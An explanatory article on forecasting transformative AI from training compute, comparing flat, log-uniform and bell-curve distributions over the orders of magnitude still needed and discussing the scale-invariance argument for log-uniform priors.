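# Log-uniform and flat distributions over the compute still needed for transformative AI

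## Compute, orders of magnitude, and the amount still needed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Nobody knows the amount, which might be ten times what the largest training run uses now, a million times, or more than anyone will ever assemble. Forecasters therefore assign probabilities to the possible amounts, and the distribution they choose has a large effect on the dates they get. The simplest distribution gives the same probability to every further factor of ten within some range. It is called log-uniform, though forecasters often just call it flat.

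Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication inside a chip. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on its data. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to do this. For a language model, the total grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training data.

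Developers often leave a model's training compute out of their papers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates many of the missing figures, as its *Estimation* explains. When a developer has disclosed too little for such an estimate, Epoch AI infers the probable training compute from the model's benchmark scores.

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, about seventy times as much. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026.

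No public estimate of training compute in FLOP has turned up for the closed frontier models of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. But calculating the number of operations also requires the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for today's level is therefore a convention, and the true frontier may well be higher.

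An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so +6 OOMs means a million times as much. Training GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 took about 10^23.5, 10^25.3 and 10^26.7 FLOP, respectively. GPT-4 is therefore 1.8 OOMs above GPT-3, and Grok 4 is 1.4 OOMs above GPT-4. If the true frontier were three times Grok 4's compute, it would be less than half an OOM higher.

The first of two reasons for counting this way is the wide range of compute involved. If training compute were marked on an ordinary ruler with Grok 4 at one metre, GPT-4 would be at about four centimetres, GPT-3 at just over half a millimetre, and a run six OOMs larger than Grok 4 at a thousand kilometres.

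The second reason is that each multiplication of compute by the same factor seems to improve performance by a similar amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and finds that model scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe across sizes, the average slope is about 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at that slope a tenfold increase in compute alone would cover a bit more than a third of the gap.

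Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI performance on exams that people also take by about one standard deviation of human performance, though its author considers the estimate very uncertain.

Additional OOMs quickly become expensive. Epoch AI estimated that if the United States spent the Apollo program's peak share of national income, about $244 billion a year, for three years, it could carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only 2.4 OOMs above Grok 4.

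### Effective compute and the rate of algorithmic progress

Researchers also learn to get more from each operation. Effective compute accounts for this. It is the training compute that the algorithms of some fixed year would have needed to reach the same performance. If new algorithms reach a given performance with a tenth of the FLOP that those older algorithms needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new algorithms counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

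Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed, so they add on a logarithmic scale. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. This equals fivefold growth in physical compute multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms.

The threefold figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists this estimate with three others. These estimates appear here as yearly factors, along with the newer figure from Ho and colleagues.

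| What falls over time | Factor per year | Range | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for a fixed performance, language models | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 2.3 |
| Training compute for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark | 2.5 | 1.4–8 | 2.5 |
| Price of running an open model at a fixed score on science questions, net of cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | 2.0 |
| Training compute for a fixed score on the combined capability scale | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 |
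| Training compute, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1 | none given | about 26 |

These five figures do not all measure the same quantity. The third row gives the cost of using a model, which affects how many copies somebody can run but does not directly affect how large a training run has to be. ImageNet is a narrow task that researchers have tuned for, and Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* warns that progress on any one narrow task probably overstates progress in general.

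Ho and colleagues reached the sixfold estimate by subtraction. They measured how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, then credited algorithms with the improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain. The less capability compute adds, the more credit algorithms get. Capability rises much more slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 family than in the two older families, so using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold yearly gain, compared with four- or fivefold using the others. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. With four models in each family, a range of 1 to 50 seems a fair description of the method's uncertainty.

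The last row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to identify the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Even after adding generous estimates from the literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

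They found much of the rest when they varied the scale. They compared the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they accounted for a gain of 3,360 times. About 88% of that gain, in logarithmic terms, came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years.

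This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had about 29 million parameters. But if the finding holds even roughly, no single exchange rate converts FLOP into effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues replace the rate with a function f(C), defined so that training the new way with C/f(C) operations matches training the old way with C operations. If f is constant, effective compute is physical compute times that constant, but if f grows with C, the yearly rate of progress depends on the size of the run and on which old algorithm is the reference.

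### Why training compute is hard to pin down

Training now has two substantial phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for success, which strengthens whatever worked. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so forecasters could ignore post-training.

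That changed around September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough illustration. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

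OpenAI seems to have made use of this. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Each earlier whole-number version of GPT had taken about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and another such step would have put GPT-5 near 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its physical training compute, or less than half an OOM more. Capability advanced a long way over the same period.

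This doesn't refute the approach. A forecaster can count the new methods as algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI expected the growth of training runs to resume, because post-training would soon be too large a share of the total to keep growing at its early pace. But forecasters do have to decide which compute to count. The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute, and OpenAI's total research compute probably rose between the two models, as spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It's also unclear whether a large model's compute belongs in a small model's total if the large one writes the small one's training data.

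How much training compute is enough depends on how much compute the model can use at run time, which forecasts often leave unstated. Developers can train a model longer so that it needs less compute to run, and Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that one to two extra OOMs of training save about one OOM at run time. Conversely, using more compute for each answer can make up for a smaller training run.

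### The two-step forecast

In a forecast of this type, the forecaster first asks how much compute would suffice for transformative AI with the algorithms of a given year. This unknown amount is the compute requirement, and the forecaster's beliefs about it form the requirement distribution. The forecaster then projects how large training runs will become and how much algorithms will improve. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which stated its requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms.

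A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A hypothetical forecaster starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and today's algorithms, and is sure that today's largest training run used too little compute for transformative AI.

| Scale-up that would first suffice | Compute requirement (FLOP) | Credence | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to +1 OOM | 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ | 10% | 10% |
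| +1 to +2 OOMs | 5 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ | 20% | 30% |
| +2 to +3 OOMs | 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ | 30% | 60% |
| +3 to +4 OOMs | 5 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20% | 80% |
| more than +4 OOMs, or no amount | above 5 × 10³⁰, or none | 20% | – |

The cumulative probability for a given scale-up is the chance that a scale-up of that size or smaller would be enough. It never decreases as the scale-up gets larger, but it need not reach 100%, since there may be some chance that no amount of compute is enough.

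Density is credence per unit of the axis, so whether it rises or falls with larger scale-ups can depend on the unit. In this example, the density per OOM rises from 0.1 in the first row to 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The density per FLOP falls steeply, because each row covers ten times as many FLOP as the row above. The third row holds three times the credence of the first, but spreads it over a hundred times as many FLOP. Calling a distribution "flat" is therefore meaningful only if the unit is specified.

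To get from the table to a date, write F(x) for the cumulative probability at a scale-up of x OOMs. Let g(t) be the OOMs by which the largest training run in year t exceeds today's, and a(t) the OOMs of algorithmic progress between now and then. The probability that a run large enough is possible by year t is

F(g(t) + a(t)).

If training runs have grown tenfold by then and algorithms need a tenth of the compute, the sum is 2 orders of magnitude and the invented forecaster's answer is 30%. Larger training runs can be represented by a marker moving right along the axis, and better algorithms by shifting the whole distribution left. Alternatively, a forecaster can leave the distribution where it is and measure the marker in effective compute. Both methods give the same answer, but a forecaster who shifts the distribution and also uses effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice.

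Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a(t) uncertain. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain adds up to 2.4 OOMs and a sixfold gain to 3.9. The first figure falls in the third row of the table and the second at the far end of the fourth. Gundlach and colleagues also found that algorithmic gains depend on scale. If new algorithms help more at larger scales, they cut large requirements by more OOMs than small ones, so the distribution narrows as it moves left.

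All of this assumes that some amount of compute would suffice with the algorithms of the chosen year. Epoch AI gives reasons to treat compute as the main constraint. Many of the most impressive systems of the past decade would have been far too expensive to train in 1980, even if people had known how to build them. Data seems to be a lesser obstacle, since making the best use of a hundred times more compute takes only about ten times as much data. Algorithms in several fields have also improved at about the same pace as hardware, which would make sense if researchers need large computers to discover good algorithms or to benefit from them.

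Epoch AI itself says the last point is speculative. The argument is also stronger for work done at a computer than for robotics, where useful data may stay scarce however many chips there are. A forecaster who doubts the assumption can still use the framework by putting more credence in the bottom row.

The idea of a compute requirement also assumes that people can say what would count as success. Epoch AI avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because the term leaves open whether a system must surpass every human, the top tenth, or the median one. It looks instead at effects on the economy. Transformative AI is also defined by such effects, which depend on how fast people adopt a system as well as on what the system can do. The compute requirement therefore makes most sense as the amount needed to train a system that could bring about those effects once people put it to use.

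A smooth trend in benchmark scores doesn't locate the threshold either, because nobody knows which score on Ho and colleagues' scale would correspond to an industrial revolution. Two forecasters can agree about every curve and still differ by several OOMs on the compute required, sometimes only because they have different thresholds in mind.

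## Distributions called flat, and what each says about near and far scale-ups

A "flat" distribution can mean equal credence in each additional FLOP, in each factor of ten of compute, or in each doubling of the number of OOMs still needed. "Log-uniform" can mean either of the last two, depending on whether the forecaster takes the logarithm of the compute or of the number of OOMs. Two forecasters can therefore both call their distributions flat and still disagree almost completely about the next few OOMs.

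Suppose a forecaster is sure that the compute requirement lies between 0 and 20 OOMs above today's largest training run, or between Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The forecaster holds algorithms fixed at today's level and mostly wants to know about the first 4 OOMs, up to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra's report is a precedent for a range this wide. It combined six estimates based on biology into a distribution that spans more than 20 OOMs, as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* points out.

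In the formulas below, C is the compute requirement, C₀ is today's level, and x = log₁₀(C/C₀) is the number of OOMs between them. N is the upper end of the range, here 20, and F(k) is again the cumulative probability at k OOMs.

### Equal credence in every order of magnitude

A forecaster who is flat per OOM divides the credence equally among the factors of ten. Each of the N OOMs gets 1/N, and the first k of them together get

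F(k) = k/N.

In the example, each OOM gets 5% and the first 4 get 20%. The density per OOM is 1/N all the way along, but the density per FLOP is

p(C) = 1/(C × N × ln 10),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is about 2.3. This density is proportional to 1/C.

Counting in doublings instead of factors of ten gives the same result. Twenty OOMs are about 66 doublings, each with a credence of 1.5%. The first 4 OOMs contain about 13 of these, for a total of 20%.

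The median is +10 OOMs, or 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The average is a much worse summary, because the largest requirements dominate it. Here it is about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, or +18.3 OOMs, even though the forecaster has 92% credence that the true requirement is lower. An "expected compute requirement" quoted in FLOP may therefore reflect little more than the upper limit the forecaster chose.

### Equal credence in every FLOP

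Under a distribution that is uniform in raw compute, the density per FLOP is constant. It equals 1 divided by the width of the range in FLOP, and the cumulative probability is

F(k) = (10^k − 1)/(10^N − 1).

The credence in the first 4 OOMs is 9,999 divided by roughly 10²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. The top factor of ten contains 90% of the FLOP in the range and so gets 90% of the credence. The factor of ten below it gets 9%, the next 0.9%, and so on. The median is +19.7 OOMs.

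Probably nobody holds this view on reflection, but a forecaster could adopt it by accident if their simulation samples the number of FLOP uniformly between the two limits when it should sample the exponent uniformly. Nearly every simulated requirement would then fall within a few OOMs of the upper limit, whatever the forecaster believed about the rest of the range.

### Equal credence in every doubling of the number of orders of magnitude

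A forecaster might instead be unsure of the scale of x itself. On this view, the requirement is as likely to lie between +1 and +2 OOMs as between +2 and +4, +4 and +8, or +8 and +16. This distribution is log-uniform in the number of OOMs. Its density per OOM is

f(x) = 1/(x × ln(N/a)),

and its cumulative probability is

F(k) = ln(k/a)/ln(N/a),

where a is the smallest scale-up that the forecaster considers possible. The density per FLOP is 1/(C × ln(C/C₀) × ln(N/a)), which falls faster than 1/C.

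The cut-off a is necessary because the interval between 0 and 1 contains infinitely many halvings (from 1 to ½, from ½ to ¼, and so on), and each would get the same credence. With a cut-off of 1, the first 4 OOMs get ln 4/ln 20, or 46%. With a cut-off of 0.1, which puts the requirement at least 26% above today's level, they get ln 40/ln 200, or 70%. With a cut-off of 0.01 they get 79%, and their share approaches 100% as the cut-off approaches zero.

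The median is the square root of aN, which is +4.5 OOMs for a cut-off of 1 and +1.4 OOMs for a cut-off of 0.1. It's hard to think of evidence that would settle whether the smallest possible scale-up is 0.1 or 1 OOMs, so a forecaster who uses this distribution is letting an arbitrary choice determine much of the answer.

A cut-off of 1 also has the odd consequence that the forecaster gives no credence to the first OOM and then 23% to the second. A density proportional to 1/(x + 1) removes this jump and puts 53% on the first 4 OOMs, but the 1 in that formula is as arbitrary as the cut-off.

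This distribution also depends heavily on what the forecaster takes as today's level of compute. With a cut-off of 0.1 OOMs, it puts about 30% of the credence between Grok 4's compute and three times that amount, yet the uncertainty about the frontier's compute is at least a factor of three. A distribution that is flat per OOM over the same 20 OOMs puts only 2.4% there.

### A bell curve for comparison

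A peaked distribution concentrates credence around a central estimate. The usual choice is a bell curve over OOMs, which statisticians call log-normal when they express it in raw compute. With centre m and standard deviation s, its density per OOM is

f(x) = exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²))/(s√(2π)),

and its cumulative probability is

F(k) = Φ((k − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a centre of +10 OOMs and a standard deviation of 3. A scale-up of 4 OOMs is then two standard deviations below the centre, and the credence at or below it is about 2%. The curve extends past both ends of the range, but it places only about 0.04% beyond each, so cutting it off there hardly changes anything.

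| Requirement distribution over 0 to +20 OOMs | First OOM | First 4 OOMs | Median | Last 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat per OOM | 5% | 20% | +10 | 50% |
| Uniform in raw compute | about 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁶ | +19.7 | all but 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 1 | 0% | 46% | +4.5 | 23% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 0.1 | 43% | 70% | +1.4 | 13% |
| Bell curve, centre +10, standard deviation 3 | 0.1% | 2% | +10 | 50% |

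The flat distribution and the bell curve have the same median and the same credence in the last 10 OOMs, but their credences in the first 4 OOMs differ by a factor of nine. Two forecasters who publish only their medians could therefore seem to agree while holding very different views about the next few scale-ups.

The differences would matter for an actual decision. The Apollo-scale training run would use 2.4 OOMs more compute than Grok 4. The forecaster who is flat per OOM gives it a 12% chance of being enough with today's algorithms, while the one with the bell curve gives it 0.5%. Under the distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs, the chance is 29% or 60%, depending on the cut-off.

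A requirement distribution can also be nearly flat without anyone choosing that shape. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% credence to each of five rival theories of the requirement, and represents them by bell curves centred on +2, +6, +10, +14 and +18 OOMs, each with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs and confined to the range. The combined distribution puts about 18% on the first 4 OOMs, close to the flat distribution's 20%. Almost all of that 18% comes from the theories centred on +2 and +6. Combining several biological estimates, as Cotra did, can similarly produce a broad distribution even if every component has a clear peak.

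### How much the end points decide

Under the flat distribution, the credence in the first 4 OOMs is 4 divided by the width of the range, so the forecaster's choice of upper end also determines the near-term probability. The other distributions depend on the upper end to different degrees.

| Credence in the first 4 OOMs if the range ends at | +10 | +20 | +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat per OOM | 40% | 20% | 13% |
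| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 1 | 60% | 46% | 41% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Uniform in raw compute | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |

The distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs is less sensitive to the upper end, because raising that end from +20 to +30 adds only about 0.6 of a doubling. The same change barely affects the bell curve in the example, which has almost no credence between +20 and +30. The bell curve's near-term probability depends on its centre and width. Moving the centre from +10 to +8 with the same standard deviation would give the first 4 OOMs about 9%.

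The near-term figure depends much more on where the distribution ends than on how sharply it ends. A flat distribution that stops at +20 gives the twentieth OOM 5% and the twenty-first nothing, which looks artificial. The forecaster could instead keep the density flat up to +15 and then let it decline linearly to zero at +25. The declining part has the same total credence as the 5 OOMs it replaces, so every OOM up to +15 still gets 5% and the first 4 still get 20%.

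Upper limits tend to be soft in practice. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives one from the compute needed to train a large model to emulate human reasoning. Epoch AI calls this bound soft because developers may find a more efficient way to automate such reasoning.

The lower end of the range also matters. If the forecaster rules out the first 2 OOMs and stays flat from +2 to +20, the first 4 OOMs get 2/18 of the probability, or 11%. Forecasters who start the range near today's level usually do so because existing training runs have not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI adjusted its distribution for this reason when the largest runs had used around 10²⁵ FLOP.

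*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows how much can depend on the choice of range even when the source is the same. It uses a central training requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP and allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. It calls this the requirement for artificial general intelligence but takes the figures from Cotra's estimates for transformative AI. Its range is 8 OOMs wide, whereas Cotra's full distribution spans more than 20.

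If a forecaster treated the limits in *GATE* as the hard ends of a flat distribution, each OOM between them would get 12.5% probability, compared with 5% in the 20-OOM example. But the first 4 OOMs above Grok 4 would get none, because the range would begin 6.3 OOMs above it.

That comparison understates the near-term probability because Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, the whole range would shift down by about 2.9 OOMs and begin at +3.4. The first 4 OOMs would then get about 7%, which is still only about a third of the 20% in the example. The narrower range gives more credence to each OOM it includes, but it includes very little of the first 4 OOMs.

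### Leaving room for no amount being enough

So far the forecaster has been certain that some amount of compute in the range would suffice. To drop that assumption, the forecaster can set aside a credence r for the possibility that no amount in the range does, and scale everything else down. The flat distribution becomes

F(k) = (1 − r) × k/N.

Setting aside 15% lowers the probability on the first 4 OOMs from 20% to 17%, and on the last 10 from 50% to 42.5%. The median rises from +10 to +11.8 OOMs, because the first 50% must now come from the remaining 85%. If the forecaster sets aside more than half, the cumulative probability never reaches 50% within the range, so the forecast has no median.

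Reserving the same 15% under the other distributions lowers the credence in the first 4 OOMs from 46% to 39%, from 70% to 59%, and from 2.2% to 1.9%. Each falls by the same proportion, so a modest reserve matters much less than the choice of shape.

For any scale-up within a flat range, reserving some credence for the possibility that no scale-up in the range is enough has the same effect as extending the range. A reserve of 15% with an upper end of +20 OOMs gives the same cumulative probabilities up to +20 as an upper end of about +23.5 with no reserve, since 20/0.85 is about 23.5. Two forecasters with these distributions would therefore give identical probabilities for the first 4 OOMs. They disagree only about what lies beyond +20, where one thinks that a few more OOMs would certainly be enough and the other may think that more compute would never help.

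### Why a flat distribution needs an end

A forecaster who has no idea where the range stops still has to choose an upper end, because no probability distribution can give every OOM the same credence forever. If each OOM gets 1%, a hundred OOMs use up all the credence, and any smaller positive share also runs out after enough OOMs. If each gets zero, the total is zero. In terms of density per FLOP, integrating 1/C from today's level C₀ to a higher level C gives ln(C/C₀), which grows without limit as C increases.

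Statisticians call a distribution improper if its total is infinite in this way. An improper flat distribution still gives relative probabilities, such as the first 4 OOMs being twice as probable as the next 2, but it doesn't give the probability of the first 4. Starting with a finite range of N OOMs and extending it indefinitely doesn't help, because the probability of the first 4, which is 4/N, shrinks towards zero. The forecaster then becomes nearly certain that any given scale-up would be too small.

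Statisticians sometimes start from an improper distribution when they expect the data to turn it into a proper one. For example, someone weighing an object can start with no limits on its weight and still end with a sensible range around the scale's reading. The available evidence about compute does not make the distribution proper, because the failure of today's runs to produce transformative AI rules out only the amounts below today's level and leaves the infinite range above it unchanged.

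The forecaster therefore has to choose an upper end or let the density fall fast enough with distance that its total is finite. A density proportional to 1/x falls too slowly, so the distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs needs an upper end as well as a lower cut-off.

Credences can add up to 100% without an end point if they decline by a steady percentage with each OOM. For example, suppose the first OOM gets 5% and each later one gets 95% of the credence of the one before. The first 4 OOMs then get 18.5%, the median is +13.5 OOMs, and about 36% of the credence lies beyond +20. For the first few OOMs, this distribution is almost the same as a flat one over 20 OOMs, but the arbitrary choice is now the rate of decline instead of the end point.

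### Why a flatter distribution can shorten or lengthen a forecast

Compared with a peaked distribution over the same range, a flat one puts less credence around the peak and more away from it. If the peak is in the middle, both ends gain credence. For example, replacing the bell curve centred on +10 with the flat distribution raises the credence on the first 4 OOMs from 2% to 20%, and does the same for the last 4.

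The effect on the forecast depends on the size of the scale-up. The 10th percentile falls from +6.2 to +2 OOMs, while the 90th rises from +13.8 to +18. The forecaster now considers it much more likely that 4 OOMs are enough, but the probability that 14 are enough falls from 91% to 70%. The median stays at +10 because the bell curve is symmetric about the middle of the range.

If the peak is close to today's level, widening the distribution mostly lengthens the forecast. A forecaster whose bell curve is centred at +3 OOMs with a standard deviation of 1 puts 84% of their credence on the first 4 OOMs. If the standard deviation rises to 4, the centre stays at +3 and no credence falls below today's level, that share drops to 48% and the median moves from +3 to about +4.2. A flat distribution over 20 OOMs puts 20% on the first 4 and has a median of +10. The median rises because credence can spread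 only 3 OOMs below the original peak before it reaches today's level, but 17 OOMs above it.

Switching to a flat distribution over N OOMs raises the probability of the first k OOMs only if the old distribution gave them less than k/N. In the 20-OOM example, the threshold for the first 4 OOMs is 20%. The bell curve centred on +10 gives them less than that, so switching from it raises the near-term probability. Both versions of the distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs give them more, so switching from either lowers it. Advice to "be more uncertain" can therefore raise or lower the near-term probability, depending on where the old distribution peaks.

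Widening can also mean raising the upper end of the range, which always lowers the near-term probability of a flat distribution. This can offset the effect of flattening, but it may take a very large extension. If the forecaster flattens the bell curve centred on +10 and also doubles the range to 40 OOMs, the first 4 OOMs still get 10%, over four times the bell curve's 2.2%. Getting back to 2.2% would take a flat range about 180 OOMs wide.

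## The case for giving every order of magnitude the same credence

The usual argument for a flat distribution starts from a forecaster's ignorance of the scale of the compute requirement, which might be nearer 10²⁸ FLOP or nearer 10⁴⁰. That ignorance should not depend on the unit used to measure compute, and only a log-uniform distribution keeps its form under every change of unit. A forecaster who accepts these premises should give every order of magnitude the same credence, at least before considering other evidence.

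This refines an older rule, the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them all equal credence. The rule is easy to apply to a die, because the possibilities are its six faces. With an unknown amount of compute, the forecaster must first decide whether the equal possibilities are FLOP, factors of ten or something else. The appeal to units is meant to provide a basis for that choice other than taste.

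### Why ignorance of scale leads to factors of ten

Suppose two forecasters know only that the requirement is some positive amount of compute. One counts in FLOP and the other in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since the forecasters have the same information, they should give the same credence to the requirement being between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ in their own units. For the second forecaster, that interval is roughly 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP.

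The two should also agree about the world, because they know the same things. So the tenfold interval starting at 10¹⁰ FLOP and the one starting near 10³⁰ FLOP must get equal credence. The same argument with other units extends this to every other pair of intervals. A distribution uniform in raw compute violates this requirement because it gives the higher interval 8.64 × 10¹⁹ times the credence of the lower one.

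The algebra is short. Let f(C) be the density per FLOP, and let a new unit turn the number C into aC. The density in the new unit, g, must put the same credence on the same physical interval, so

a × g(aC) = f(C).

If the forecaster is equally ignorant in both units, g and f are the same function, and so

a × f(aC) = f(C).

Setting C to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. This holds for every a, so the density is proportional to 1/C and the distribution is log-uniform. On an axis marked in OOMs, changing the unit shifts the density by log₁₀ a, and only a constant density stays the same under every such shift.

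Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived the rule in this way for several statistical problems. His guiding principle was that people should assign the same probabilities in two problems if they have the same prior information about both. In one example, two observers whose watches run at different speeds want to estimate how often a random event occurs. Neither knows the absolute time scale of the process, so both must use the same formula for their prior, and only a prior proportional to one over the rate lets them agree.

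Jaynes credits the 1/C rule to the statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who had a slightly different reason for it. If a positive quantity has a density proportional to one over its value, so does its square, its cube or any other power of it. Someone who uses the rule therefore doesn't have to decide which power is the natural one.

Giving every OOM the same credence produces consistent forecasts for compute and data. The compute requirement grows roughly as the square of the data requirement, so a range of 20 OOMs of compute corresponds to 10 OOMs of data. A forecaster who spreads credence evenly over the OOMs of data gives the first 2 of 10 a 20% probability, and one who does the same for compute gives the first 4 of 20 the same 20%. If each forecaster were instead uniform over the raw quantity, they would disagree enormously.

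Wolfram Data Repository's *A Catalog of Jeffreys Priors* derives the same rule from inversion. The spread of a bell curve can be written as a standard deviation or as its reciprocal, and the catalogue claims that only a density proportional to one over the value has the same form in both versions. This is too strong, because a bell curve over OOMs centred at exactly one unit also keeps its form when inverted. Inversion rules out lopsided distributions, but ruling out a peak also requires the form to stay the same when the units change.

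### How much ignorance the argument needs

The argument depends mostly on the step about units. It assumes that two forecasters would write down the same formula before comparing units, which is reasonable only if they can infer nothing from a number without its unit. Converting a finished distribution from one unit to another requires no such assumption, because the conversion never changes what the distribution implies about the world. For example, a bell curve centred on 10³⁶ FLOP becomes an equivalent one centred on about 10¹⁶ petaFLOP/s-days.

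No real forecaster is completely ignorant. Everyone in this debate knows, for example, that 10¹⁰ operations, which a phone performs in well under a second, will not train a transformative system. Jaynes still thought complete ignorance was a legitimate idealisation, and compared people who reject it to someone who rejects Euclidean geometry because physical points don't exist. If a person knows only that a quantity lies between two values, his method keeps the shape of the density between them, sets it to zero outside, and scales it so that the total probability is 100%.

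Adding limits weakens the symmetry, because multiplying every possible requirement by a thousand now pushes some of them past the upper limit and so changes the problem. The case then rests on the judgment that no factor of ten inside the range deserves more credence than another. The argument also gives no basis for choosing the range, although the near-term credence depends heavily on it.

Another difference from Jaynes's problems is that his statisticians expect data, often a lot of it, so their starting distribution soon matters little. Jeffreys proposed a general rule that derives the starting distribution from the probability model linking the unknown quantity to the data. A compute forecaster has no agreed model of that kind and no stream of repeated measurements, so mistakes in a flat distribution borrowed from Jaynes's setting can persist for years.

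### Even odds at 10³³ FLOP

Two commenters debated the rule at length in an online discussion of Cotra's report. The report estimates how much computation evolution performed in producing human intelligence, and the commenters took 10⁴³ FLOP as the amount needed to repeat that process by brute force. The critic questioned whether the number was useful, asking if anyone's forecast would change had the estimate been 10⁶⁰ instead.

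The defender reasoned that if about 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) separate the compute available at the time from the upper limit, a typical OOM gets about 5%, and if 40 do, it gets about 2.5%. The critic then asked whether the defender would apply this reasoning to any algorithm. If a known method solves a problem with Y times more computation than people have, the critic asked, is there really a 50% chance that a related method needs only √Y times more?

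The defender accepted the general pattern, but not the condition that the method using less compute be related to the one using more. If 10⁴³ FLOP is enough to do something and 10²³ is not, with everything else held fixed, the first guess should be even odds that 10³³ is enough. The median of a flat distribution over those 20 OOMs is 10³³, which is ten billion times the lower limit and one ten-billionth of the upper limit.

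The same distribution gives 20% to the next 4 OOMs. The defender called this a fine first estimate for somebody who uses only this consideration, but added that nobody would actually forecast that way. Even so, the defender thought 20% was better than what most communities believed. Training runs have since covered most of those 4 OOMs, with Grok 4's training compute 3.7 OOMs above 10²³ FLOP.

The defender holds that the rule applies to any unknown number between two widely separated limits, not just to AI. The number could be the amount of resources needed by the best known method, the amount needed by the best method people could discover in a century, or the mass of a random object in the universe. The critic offered interstellar travel as a counterexample. If somebody showed that a fuel with Y times the energy density of today's would get a ship to another star, the rule would imply a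 50% chance that √Y times was enough. The defender accepts this implication, but only for a person who knows nothing about rockets.

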